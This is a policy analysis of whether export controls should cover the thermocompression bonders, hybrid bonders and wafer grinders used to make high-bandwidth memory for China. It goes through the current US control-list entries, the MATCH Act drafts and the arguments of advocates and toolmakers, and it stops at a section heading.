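# Objections to export controls on chip bonders and wafer-thinning tools

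## What bonders and wafer-thinning tools do, and which export rules reach them

Chip bonders join semiconductor chips to one another or to a wafer. Wafer-thinning tools grind and polish a finished wafer to a fraction of its original thickness. The industry calls both back-end equipment, meaning the tools that thin, cut, stack, package and test chips after their circuits are made. Front-end equipment, such as lithography, etching and deposition machines, makes the circuits. Governments that restrict chip technology have focused on front-end equipment. For decades, packaging was the cheap part of the business, and few officials worried about who could buy the machines for it.

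High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has made bonding and wafer thinning, a cheap part of chipmaking, important. HBM is a stack of thinned DRAM chips (DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory) connected by vertical wiring and placed beside a processor. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on HBM because a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence for HBM going to China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers. China can respond by making its own HBM, but it needs bonders and grinders to do so, and most of these come from companies in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Europe. Some in Washington therefore want to deny China the tools too. Toolmakers, trade groups and allied governments object for reasons ranging from lost revenue to sovereignty.

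The objections are hard to judge without knowing what the machines do and what the law already covers. The usual summaries of the law refer to controls on "packaging equipment", but that phrase covers several quite different machines, and the controls apply to only some of them.

### From a DRAM wafer to a memory stack

A memory maker starts with a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and about 775 micrometres thick, and builds several hundred DRAM chips on its front face. This step is similar for other DRAM, but HBM also needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), metal-filled holes that carry signals from one layer of the stack to the next. An etching machine cuts thousands of holes, typically a few micrometres wide and tens of micrometres deep, into each chip. Other tools line the holes with an insulator and fill them with copper.

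At this stage the vias stop a short way into the silicon, because no production tool can etch so narrow a hole through the whole wafer and then fill it reliably. The maker therefore thins the wafer from the back to reach the copper, which is the main reason HBM needs thinning.

A wafer only 50 micrometres thick bends like paper and cracks easily, so before grinding, the maker glues its front face to a stiff carrier of glass or silicon. This step, called temporary bonding, uses different machines from those that later join chips permanently. A grinder then thins the exposed back with spinning diamond wheels, using a coarse wheel for most of the silicon and a finer one for the rest. It stops just short of the vias, and a polisher removes the layer of microscopic cracks that grinding leaves. In the next step, called the reveal etch, a plasma etcher removes the last of the silicon so that the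 vias' copper tips stick out slightly from the surface. After adding insulation and contacts to the back, the maker releases the wafer from its carrier, cuts it into chips with a blade, laser or plasma, and picks out the good ones.

A thermocompression (TC) bonder then stacks the chips. It picks up a chip, aligns it with the one below to within a micrometre or two, and presses the two together under heat so that tiny solder bumps melt and join. It repeats this for every layer, starting from a base chip that handles communication with the processor. Samsung and Micron press each chip down onto an insulating film that fills the gap between layers, while SK Hynix has relied on placing the chips, melting all the solder joints at once in an oven, and then flowing a moulding compound into the gaps.

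A hybrid bonder joins chips without solder. The chipmaker polishes each face until the copper contacts and the surrounding insulator are level to within nanometres, treats the surfaces with plasma, and brings them together. The insulators stick at room temperature, and later heating makes the copper expand and fuse. The joint has almost no height, and the contacts can sit much closer together than with solder bumps. The surfaces must be extremely clean, because one stray particle can hold two chips apart and ruin the stack. HBM makers used solder bumps for generations up to HBM3E, and see hybrid bonding as the way to build taller stacks.

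How thin the chips must be follows from simple division. The industry standard for HBM4 allows a stack about 775 micrometres high, the same as one unthinned wafer. A stack with twelve memory chips and one base chip has thirteen layers:

775 ÷ 13 ≈ 59.6 micrometres each

That figure is the maximum, before any allowance for joints or casing. If each of the twelve solder joints takes up an illustrative 10 micrometres, the joints use 120 micrometres and leave (775 − 120) ÷ 13, or about 50 micrometres, for each chip. With sixteen memory chips, each chip can be at most 45.6 micrometres thick before allowing for joints and about 36 after. The grinder therefore has to remove more than nine-tenths of every wafer, evenly, without breaking it. On the same assumption about joint size, hybrid bonding would recover most of the 160 micrometres that solder joints take up in a sixteen-chip stack.

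### Who makes the tools

The main suppliers of each tool are mostly based in the same country. The last column of the table refers to a list of countries that the United States exempts from parts of its rules on foreign-made equipment.

| Supplier | Headquarters | Main tools for HBM | Country on the US exemption list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | TC bonders | No |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | TC bonders | No |
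| ASMPT | Singapore | TC and hybrid bonders | No |
| Kulicke and Soffa | Singapore | TC bonders | No |
| Besi | Netherlands | Hybrid and TC bonders | Yes |
| EV Group | Austria | Temporary bonders; hybrid bonders for whole wafers | Yes |
| SUSS | Germany | Temporary bonders; hybrid bonders for whole wafers | Yes |
| Disco | Japan | Grinders, polishers, dicing saws | Yes |
| Tokyo Seimitsu | Japan | Grinders, polishers, dicing saws | Yes |

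Two of these companies have ties to more than one country. ASMPT is listed in Hong Kong, and Kulicke and Soffa was founded in Pennsylvania and is listed on an American exchange. None of the nine has its sole headquarters in the United States, so an American rule that applied only to American factories would cover almost none of this equipment.

### How US rules reach a foreign machine

American export law gives each controlled item a coded entry in the Commerce Control List, and the codes for chip-making equipment begin with 3B. A countrywide control requires a licence to send an item to anyone in a given country. An end-user control depends on who receives the item, whether or not the item is on the list, and works mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the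 item, such as make advanced chips.

All of these rules apply only to goods over which the United States claims jurisdiction. For a machine built in Korea or Japan, that claim usually rests on a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that are produced with US technology or contain products of that technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added two such rules for chip equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One is countrywide and covers a short list of the most sensitive tools. The other covers a much longer list, but only when the buyer has a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List, which the Bureau gives to firms it links to advanced chip production in China.

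The test for US content is easy to meet. The Bureau found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one. If a foreign machine on the relevant list contains even one chip, that is therefore a warning flag the exporter must resolve before shipping. Every modern bonder and grinder contains chips, so whether the rules cover one usually depends on whether it is on the list, rather than on its US content.

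### What the control list covers

Entry 3B001 lists the tools that the Bureau regards as specific to advanced chips, and most recent additions need a licence for any destination in China. It covers machines for growing crystal layers, implanting ions, etching, depositing films, handling wafers, lithography and cleaning, but no bonders or grinders.

It does contain two machines that stand right next to them in the HBM process. Item 3B001.c.4 is a TSV etcher, defined by three figures:

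- an etch rate above 7 micrometres a minute
- a variation in depth across the wafer of no more than 2 per cent
- holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide

Item 3B001.c.3 covers the reveal etcher, which by definition must be able to compensate for differences in wafer thickness. A technical note links these differences to the preceding grinding step. The drafters clearly had the whole sequence in mind, but they did not list the grinder, whose errors the etcher corrects.

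Item c.3 may also explain why people speak loosely of controls on packaging equipment. The Bureau accurately describes it as "etch equipment used to package a chip containing a through-silicon via", but a hurried reader could easily think it covers packaging tools in general. The same rule also restricts design software for combining several chips in one package, another packaging control unrelated to bonders.

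Entries 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in making older ones. The Bureau requires a licence for these tools when the buyer is a Footnote 5 firm, but it did not think a countrywide requirement was justified. 3B993 covers ion implantation, etching, deposition, lithography, annealing, cleaning and inspection equipment. 3B994 covers ion implanters and certain optical measuring tools. Neither entry covers bonders or wafer-thinning tools.

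That leaves 3B991, an older catch-all entry that most accounts of the chip controls skip. It does list die bonders. Under equipment for assembling integrated circuits, it covers software-driven die bonders that meet all of these conditions:

- special design for "hybrid integrated circuits"
- a stage that travels more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction
- placement accuracy finer than 10 micrometres either way

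"Hybrid integrated circuit" is an old term for an assembly of bare chips and other components joined into one unit, and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. A modern TC bonder easily surpasses the entry's accuracy figure, but a classification lawyer would have to judge whether its maker specially designed it for hybrid integrated circuits. The entry mentions neither memory stacks nor thermocompression.

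The next line, which covers software-driven equipment for producing multiple bonds in a single operation, may fit better. On a plain reading, it includes a TC bonder that joins thousands of solder bumps in one press, and arguably a hybrid bonder too, although its listed examples (beam lead, chip carrier and tape bonders) come from a much earlier period of packaging. This is an inference from the wording, and a company would want an official classification before relying on either reading.

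For thinning, the nearest item in 3B991 is equipment specially designed for processing the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres "and the subsequent separation thereof". The entry does not use the word "grinder", but an HBM grinder does thin wafers to well below 100 micrometres. However, the quoted words seem to require equipment that also separates the wafer, and a note excludes single-side lapping and polishing machines. A combined line that thins and cuts wafers is therefore the most likely to be covered, and an ordinary polisher the least likely.

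The Bureau controls items in 3B991 for anti-terrorism reasons only, which does not by itself require a licence for China, so an American-made die bonder in this entry can go to an ordinary Chinese packaging house without one. The exporter needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, or if an end-use control applies because the tool will help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant. HBM counts as advanced for this purpose because the Bureau rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM in December 2024 expressly to capture stacked memory. It is less certain how far the end-use control reaches a site that only stacks and packages finished chips.

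A US supplier needs a licence to send any listed item to a Chinese company for use in developing or producing chip equipment, including nearly everything in 3B991. Part of this control used to cover only front-end tools, but the Bureau removed that limit in December 2024, partly to end arguments about which tools were front-end and which were back-end. So if a Chinese-designed bonder fits the 3B991 description, US law restricts the parts that go into it, while a finished bonder from Korea can usually enter China without a US licence.

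These entries appear to have remained in place since then. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports no substantive update to the equipment controls after December 2024.

### Exempt countries, and Korea and Singapore

The December 2024 rule exempts 33 countries from most requirements of the two foreign direct product rules, on the grounds that their governments belong to the international export-control regimes and can restrict the tools on their own. The exempt countries include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, but not South Korea or Singapore.

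The rules treat South Korean and Singaporean bonders differently when determining whether they need American licences. The difference depends on Country Group A:5, a classification for the closest partners of the US in export control, which includes South Korea but not Singapore.

Whether a 3B991 bonder needs a licence to go to a Chinese plant with the Footnote 5 mark depends on where it ships from and where its maker has its headquarters. Hanmi needs no licence to ship one from Korea, because the rule there covers only 3B993 tools, and only where Korea has no equivalent control. ASMPT and Kulicke and Soffa do need a licence to ship a comparable machine from Singapore, where the longer list applies and includes 3B991. Malaysia is also outside A:5, but Besi can ship a bonder from its factory there without a licence, because a company with headquarters in an exempt country needs one only for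 3B993 tools. Disco needs no licence under either rule to ship grinders from Japan.

| Exporter's headquarters | Place of shipment | Licence for a 3B991 bonder to a Footnote 5 plant |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | South Korea | No |
| Singapore | Singapore | Yes |
| Netherlands | Netherlands | No |
| Netherlands | Malaysia | No |
| Japan | Japan | No |

The burden therefore falls on the Singapore companies, but the rules ease it when there is foreign availability, meaning a comparable foreign-made product that the requirement does not cover. In that case, the Bureau reviews applications case by case unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a stricter policy. Korean TC bonders meet this test, so a Singapore applicant can cite Hanmi's.

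Whether the end-user rule covers a sale depends as much on the buyer's Footnote 5 mark as on the seller's location. China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is the Chinese company best placed to make HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, from April 2026, gives Entity List dates for the chipmaker SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC, but none for CXMT. A buyer that is not on the list cannot carry Footnote 5, and without that mark the end-user rule does not restrict the sale, even if the bonder comes from Singapore. In effect, existing US law puts no countrywide control on any bonder or grinder, and its narrower controls do not cover most sales by the companies that make them.

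### The MATCH Act

Congress may change this. On 2 April, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act. The bill would direct the administration to persuade allied governments to adopt US controls on chip equipment and, if they did not do so by a deadline, to extend those controls to the allies' companies. Later that month, Baumgartner offered a rewritten text in committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The two versions differ in ways that affect memory tools.

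Both use the same basic test for what the substitute calls "key chokepoint" equipment. A chokepoint is generally an input that few suppliers make and that the target needs and cannot soon replace. The bill uses a narrower definition, under which a tool or component qualifies if the United States can claim jurisdiction over it and officials determine that no country of concern makes it both in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. China is the relevant country of concern here.

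The test depends almost entirely on the state of Chinese industry. A tool can pass even if it has six competing suppliers outside China, or if Chinese firms make it well but in small numbers, or in bulk but to a lower standard. The April bill fixed the comparison at the date of enactment. The substitute dropped that date and provides for yearly reviews, so a tool could lose its status once a Chinese maker caught up.

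Besides the test, each text has a minimum list of tools to be covered. The April bill listed all TSV deposition and etch tools "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", as well as immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etchers and cobalt deposition tools. It also covered everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 unless officials decided otherwise. The House substitute removed the TSV wording but kept all of 3B001 and 3B002. It also kept the lithography item from 3B993, but without that item's upper and lower limits on alignment accuracy.

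Fewer TSV tools drop off the minimum list than a comparison of the two lists suggests. The TSV etcher and the reveal etcher stay on it because 3B001 covers both. The list loses equipment that falls short of the 3B001 figures, such as a slower etcher or one for shallower holes, and TSV deposition tools that no 3B001 item describes. The substitute's text is much broader than Tom's Hardware reported in April, when it wrote that an amendment had left immersion lithography as the only countrywide prohibition.

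Neither version mentions bonders, grinders or any other thinning tool. They could still come under the Act by two routes.

Officials could designate bonders and wafer-thinning tools as chokepoint tools under the substitute, which calls for a review within 90 days of enactment to identify every such tool. Its test does not exclude back-end equipment. If officials found that no Chinese firm matches the leading TC bonder or grinder in both volume and capability, a countrywide control would become possible. That finding would depend on evidence about Chinese toolmakers, which is contested.

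The other route needs no finding about the tool. Both versions contain provisions on particular Chinese plants, and these cover any "applicable item" sent there. The phrase takes in anything that is or can be made subject to US export rules, including a foreign machine with any controlled American content at all, or with a chip that presumably came off American equipment. A bonder qualifies. So, probably, does the coffee machine in the canteen, if it has a microcontroller. In the House substitute the plants are of three sorts:

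- plants in a country of concern that produce advanced chips, except existing ones that foreign companies own and operate
- plants of certain companies that a 2022 defence law singles out and that US end-user or end-use controls already restrict
- plants of any chip-equipment maker with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern

ChinaTalk identifies the companies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The April bill also named Huawei and Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker, and covered affiliates, joint ventures and research partners, all of which the substitute removed. CXMT is the company that matters for HBM. If the provision applies to it, a Japanese grinder or a Korean TC bonder could not go to a CXMT plant, even if no official ever called grinders or bonders a chokepoint.

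Servicing would also need a licence, and it is defined broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. This would be a serious restriction by itself for machines that place chips to within a micrometre.

The fallback controls apply to exports from "allied supplier countries" that have not adopted matching rules, and a country is an allied supplier only if it produces chokepoint equipment. Japan and the Netherlands clearly do. Korea and Singapore would qualify only if they make a listed tool or component, or if bonders are themselves deemed chokepoints. The minimum list includes so many components that both countries probably would qualify, but the text is not explicit.

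Reports differ on how long allies would have because they describe different versions of the bill. The April bill gave 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90, for a maximum of 240. The substitute gives 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60. Tom's Hardware reported 150 days in April, and ChinaTalk still used that figure in June, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill.

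| | April bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| TSV tools | All deposition and etch tools, by name | Those in 3B001 |
| Bonders and grinders | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Any item to certain Chinese plants | Yes | Yes, for fewer plants |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry of the Act | After five years | After five years |

The bill's best chance of passage is now the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. The article's subject tags include the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of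 the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, his was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and they expected to release the package within days. The three bills are presumably those in Chow's report, including MATCH. As of 4 December the package had not been released, so it was unclear whether it contained the MATCH text that gives allies 150 days, the one that gives them 240, or a later compromise.

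## The case for controlling the tools

Advocates of controls on bonders and wafer-thinning tools argue that China would make less HBM, and so fewer AI accelerators, if the firms that make these tools stopped selling to it. AI accelerators need HBM, and China has to make its own because it cannot freely import it. The tools come from a few firms, nearly all in countries allied with the United States.

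Few people defend the claims about stacking and thinning, though many defend those about HBM. Most people who call for tighter tool controls never mention bonders or grinders. Their arguments may still apply to these machines, but someone has to show that they do.

### Why memory, and why the tools behind it

Hardly anyone disputes that accelerators need HBM. In their AI Frontiers article *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Grunewald and Akula note that every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, uses HBM, and that it now accounts for half of an AI chip's production cost. Chinese designers could instead use the slower memory found in graphics cards and phones. In the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues judge that memory unsuitable for running leading language models at scale.

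Imports are harder to estimate. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make 97 per cent of HBM wafers by Grunewald and Akula's count, and the countrywide control of December 2024 applies to all three. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* puts that control first among the elements of the new rules. But Chinese buyers anticipated it, and Patel and colleagues estimate that they obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement and the date of full compliance. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

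Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) wrote in June, in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3, partly through foreign offices and partner firms in third countries. HBM can also enter China legally inside finished accelerators. Grunewald and Akula point to the Trump administration's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200. The chain of argument therefore supports a claim about accelerators made in China more strongly than one about the total computing power that Chinese firms can get.

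During trade talks, Beijing asked for looser HBM controls rather than lithography machines or more access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which Patel and colleagues take as a further sign of scarcity. The request is suggestive, although negotiators also ask for what they think they can get. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would produce about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and over 5 million if memory were available for every processor that China could make.

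CXMT is already trying to build a Chinese supply of HBM. In *Export Controls and HBM*, a December 2024 guest article in ChinaTalk, Wang estimated that CXMT needed six to eight years to catch up with the HBM of that time, and thought tool restrictions could lengthen this. By April 2025, in *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, Wang had cut the estimate of CXMT's lag to three or four years. People in this debate disagree about how long tool controls would delay Chinese HBM, but nobody expects the controls to stop it for good.

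### How few suppliers there are

The usual evidence for a chokepoint in chip equipment concerns machines other than bonders and wafer-thinning tools. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chip equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. None of them is among the main makers of HBM bonders or grinders, so the figure does not show how concentrated those markets are.

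Hanmi is the clear leader in TC bonders. It puts its share of the market for HBM machines at 71.2 per cent, according to a Korean newspaper report, Herald Business' *한미반도체 “세계 1위 TC본더 5년 연장 가능성”* (2026). TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) gives a higher figure of 90 per cent, but it covers only the HBM3E generation and dates from ten months earlier, so the two figures could both be right.

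Disco's position in thinning looks similar. Morningstar's *Disco Corp* estimates that it held 60 to 70 per cent of the combined market for dicing and grinding equipment as of 2025, though its share of grinders alone could be higher or lower. The polishing market is more divided. According to Patel (2022), in *DISCO Corporation, The World Leader In Semiconductor Capital Equipment*, Applied Materials holds the majority of the market for chemical-mechanical polishing tools, Ebara of Japan has most of the rest, and Disco has only a very low share. Hybrid bonding depends on this kind of polishing, so an American company leads in at least one neighbouring step.

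The evidence on hybrid bonders ranks the suppliers but doesn't give their market shares. In Raaijmakers (2025), *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market*, an analyst at the market-research firm Yole Group calls Besi the frontrunner. Besi (2026) reported cumulative orders of more than 150 hybrid bonding systems and 18 customers. These numbers are small for a supposed chokepoint in memory, and thirty of Besi's machines are on one logic-chip maker's production lines. The market is also getting more crowded. Raaijmakers (2026), *Besi leads hybrid-bonding race, with twenty players chasing*, counts twenty platforms in development worldwide.

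Denial works only if every capable seller refuses, and market share shows only who sells today. If Hanmi stopped shipping to China, a buyer there could turn to the firms that hold the other 28.8 per cent of the market, and Hanmi's main rivals are in three different countries. Scarcity might help the advocates of controls, because in a tight market a Chinese buyer could wait a long time for another maker's machine. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Hanmi's warning that demand for its HBM equipment could outstrip supply from 2027, though a toolmaker seeking orders has a commercial reason to give such a warning.

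### What each advocate recommends

Grunewald and Akula come closest to asking for controls on chip bonders and wafer-thinning tools, though they do not name TC bonders or grinders. They point out that the December 2024 rules missed hybrid bonding equipment, and they want Washington to consider trade restrictions on the companies that make it. They also list tools that measure how well layers line up and plasma dicing tools, which separate finished chips by etching.

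Theirs is a bet on the next generation, and its timing is uncertain. According to Herald Business, Hanmi says that the standards body JEDEC is considering raising the height limit for HBM from 775 to 900 micrometres, which would put off hybrid bonding in volume production by five years. The arithmetic shows why. For a stack of sixteen memory chips and a base chip, with the same illustrative 10 micrometres for each solder joint as before:

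(900 − 160) ÷ 17 ≈ 43.5 micrometres for each chip, against about 36 under the present limit

Thicker chips are easier to handle and would let manufacturers keep using solder for longer. Hanmi leads in solder-based machines and would profit from a later switch to hybrid bonding, but it is also developing a hybrid bonder for volume use in 2029 or 2030. If that schedule is right, controlling hybrid bonders now would have little effect on HBM output before the end of the decade. It could still be worthwhile, because controls are most effective when imposed before buyers have stockpiled the tools.

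By contrast, McGuire wants broad controls. He would impose them countrywide on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers and on everything in entries 3B993 and 3B994. He names no bonders or grinders. He bases his case on the dominance of a few US and allied firms in chip equipment and on the complexity of the tools, which makes them very hard to copy. His examples are lithography, etching, deposition, ion implantation, measurement and cleaning.

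*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, includes nearly the same proposal among its nine recommendations. The committee would extend controls to components and consumables, and would grant licences only where a Chinese company already makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool. Its investigators studied the five large toolmakers that McGuire lists. They call HBM a key factor limiting China's production of AI chips, but their recommendations do not name bonders or grinders either.

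A 300-millimetre rule might cover these tools anyway. Read literally, it would cover an HBM grinder, which processes 300-millimetre wafers, and probably a TC bonder that stacks chips onto a base wafer before the wafer is cut. The committee says its rule would capture "every possible tool that can be used in an advanced line". But both documents discuss equipment for fabs, the plants that make circuits on wafers, and a good deal of thinning and stacking happens in packaging plants, so officials drafting the rule would have to decide whether it applies there.

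Patel and colleagues play down TC bonders. They write that Hanmi's machines for HBM3 are restricted but "not that instrumental", because a factory can run older bonders more slowly without much extra cost. They care more about the tools that form TSVs, which CXMT can still buy from Japanese suppliers. Nine months later, Wang and colleagues called die stacking "the major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM, citing cracked chips, warping and bonding defects. But they expected packaging to be more manageable for China, since CXMT and its packaging partners face fewer export controls there. An advocate could read this as a reason to add controls, but the stacking trouble could equally mean that CXMT lacks experience rather than machines, which export rules can't change.

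ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) disagrees with SemiAnalysis about the law, stating that export controls do not restrict the sale of bonding equipment for HBM. That is much closer to the US rules, which let Hanmi ship from Korea without an American licence. SemiAnalysis may have used "restricted" to mean something less formal. In May 2025 TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reported an unconfirmed rumour that Hanmi had told Chinese clients it would stop shipping TC bonders. Hanmi had certainly not abandoned China by March 2026, when it showed three new bonders at a trade fair in Shanghai, although those machines mount processors and finished HBM side by side and do not build the memory stacks.

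Neither Zakaria nor Wang recommends controls on bonders or grinders. Zakaria considers bonding a short-term obstacle for CXMT, and Wang thought in April 2025 that TSVs and bonding might pose fewer technological hurdles than the DRAM itself.

| Advocate or analyst | Main position on tools | Bonders | Grinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Akula | Consider restrictions on hybrid bonding, alignment measurement and plasma dicing | Hybrid only | Not named |
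| McGuire | Countrywide controls on all 300 mm tools and on 3B993 and 3B994 | Not named | Not named |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Much the same, plus components and consumables | Not named | Not named |
| Patel and colleagues | Controls on all of China, with most weight on TSV tools | TC bonders, as a lesser concern | Not named |
| Zakaria; Wang | No recommendation on stacking tools | Discussed, as a lesser hurdle | Not named |

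The case for controlling grinders is thus an inference from the manufacturing process and Disco's market share. None of these writers makes it directly.

Companies also lobby for the controls. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026), citing Reuters, describes Micron as a key force behind the new legislation. Micron competes with CXMT and would gain if CXMT struggled. This is a reason to check Micron's factual claims as carefully as those of the toolmakers on the other side, though it doesn't make Micron's argument wrong.

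### Why advocates want the whole of China covered

An end-user control works only if the exporter knows who will use the machine and the machine then stays where it is. American officials have little means of tracking a tool once it is in China. McGuire therefore prefers countrywide controls, which he considers relatively easy to implement and much less open to diversion. The lawmakers behind the MATCH Act make a similar argument. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports their concern that CXMT and four other companies could buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. A bonder is far smaller than a lithography scanner, so it should be easier to move.

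The other worry is front companies. McGuire calls GTX Semiconductor a "cut out" that its founders created to get round the restrictions on its parent organisation. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a subtler arrangement at CXMT. CXMT is on a US list of Chinese military companies, but a sister company with the same ultimate owner was on no list and bought from all five toolmakers that the committee studied.

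The committee's best figures come from Lam Research. Companies already under US restrictions at the time of sale provided 29 per cent of Lam's China revenue in 2023 and 7 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The committee infers that other buyers took the place of the listed ones. That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if Lam's other Chinese customers had grown and Washington had listed them afterwards. The committee says only that Lam "may have" shifted its sales, and it alleges no violation by any toolmaker. Lam mainly makes products for etching, deposition and cleaning.

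The argument is more direct for HBM, because one firm can make the DRAM and another can stack it, so evading controls on the DRAM maker requires no smuggling or shell companies. Patel and colleagues point out that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's wafers, and conclude that controls on CXMT alone would miss steps that it can outsource. Wang and colleagues describe two packaging houses separated from CXMT's plant in Hefei by only a street or a wall. One of them, Xinfeng, earns more than 99 per cent of its revenue from CXMT. If a rule named only CXMT, an exporter could openly ship a TC bonder to Xinfeng. Listing Xinfeng would close that route only until CXMT found another partner.

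The committee gives two further reasons for broad controls. First, wafer size is harder to design around than a technical threshold, which a machine can be built to fall just short of. Second, a narrow list would let Chinese toolmakers concentrate on replacing a few foreign machines at a time, learning from working factories that still run on imported equipment for everything else. Controls on every tool would force them to replace everything at once. On this reasoning, controlling a grinder makes sense even if China could eventually copy it, because each extra task draws engineers and money away from the others. Grunewald and Akula are more selective, and favour controls on tools over which the United States has "meaningful leverage". Selectivity would also reduce the harm that a countrywide rule would do to Chinese buyers that have nothing to do with HBM.

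### Servicing, parts and grinding wheels

A ban on new machines does not affect those already in China. Patel and colleagues believe that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and was probably still adding equipment specific to HBM in 2025. Several advocates therefore emphasize controls on maintenance and spare parts as much as controls on sales, because a factory cannot stockpile service visits from engineers.

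American firms already face such limits. Wang reported in April 2025 that US equipment companies had told their maintenance staff to leave CXMT. Allied firms largely don't face these limits, and McGuire says they still keep people on site at advanced Chinese plants. He and the committee would use General Prohibition 10, a US rule against dealing in unlawfully exported goods. The Commerce Department would issue guidance that advanced Chinese plants have probably acquired some tools in this way, or will use them to make chips in breach of the rules. Anyone wanting to service equipment there would then need a licence. The MATCH Act would directly require a licence for servicing at key plants, and a June amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps that requirement.

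The effect of losing foreign support is uncertain even for the machines that advocates know best. ChinaTalk cites experts who think that advanced lithography and etching tools would stop working within a year without it. Its own analysis is more cautious, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could keep fixing the same machines for new employers, though replacement parts would be harder to find.

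The argument about parts applies unusually well to grinding. Diamond wheels and dicing blades wear out and need regular replacement, as Patel noted in 2022, and Disco leads the market for both grinders and their wheels. A control on wheels could therefore slow machines that China already owns. This inference also goes beyond what advocates have written, since the committee's proposal covers "consumables" without mentioning wheels, and the discussions of servicing concern front-end equipment.

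McGuire complains that allies have placed no general restriction on selling components to China's toolmakers, while the United States has put most of those toolmakers on the Entity List. He says chip tools can often use components from competing suppliers, so a Chinese firm that loses an American part can buy a Japanese one. If this is also true of bonders, a ban on finished machines would still let Chinese toolmakers build substitutes with imported parts.

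### Which claims can be tested

Whether slowing China's AI hardware justifies the harm to allies and toolmakers is a political judgement. Most steps in the argument, however, are factual claims, and whether they hold may differ between TC bonders, hybrid bonders and grinders.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators need HBM | Competitive accelerators that use other memory |
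| China cannot freely import HBM | Large continuing flows through third countries or inside finished accelerators |
| Foreign stacking and thinning tools are necessary | Chinese tools working in volume HBM production |
| A few allied firms control supply | Capable sellers outside the controls, or large stocks already in China |
| Denial would reduce HBM output | Output that poor DRAM yields or scarce wafers hold down, with bonders and grinders standing idle |
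| Less HBM means fewer Chinese accelerators | Another shortage, such as processors, that binds first |
| End-user controls leak | Bonders and grinders that stay with their declared buyers and do no work for restricted firms |
| Servicing and parts matter as much as machines | Chinese plants that keep foreign tools running without their makers' help |

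## Toolmakers and trade groups: lost China revenue and uneven rules

Chip-equipment companies and their trade groups rarely dispute that AI accelerators need HBM. They object that controls reduce their sales in China, that those sales fund research, and that a rule binding only some sellers shifts business to competitors without denying China anything. Almost all of their published arguments concern chips or chip equipment in general, so anyone applying them to bonders or grinders has to recalculate the effects for those machines.

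### How China sales pay for research

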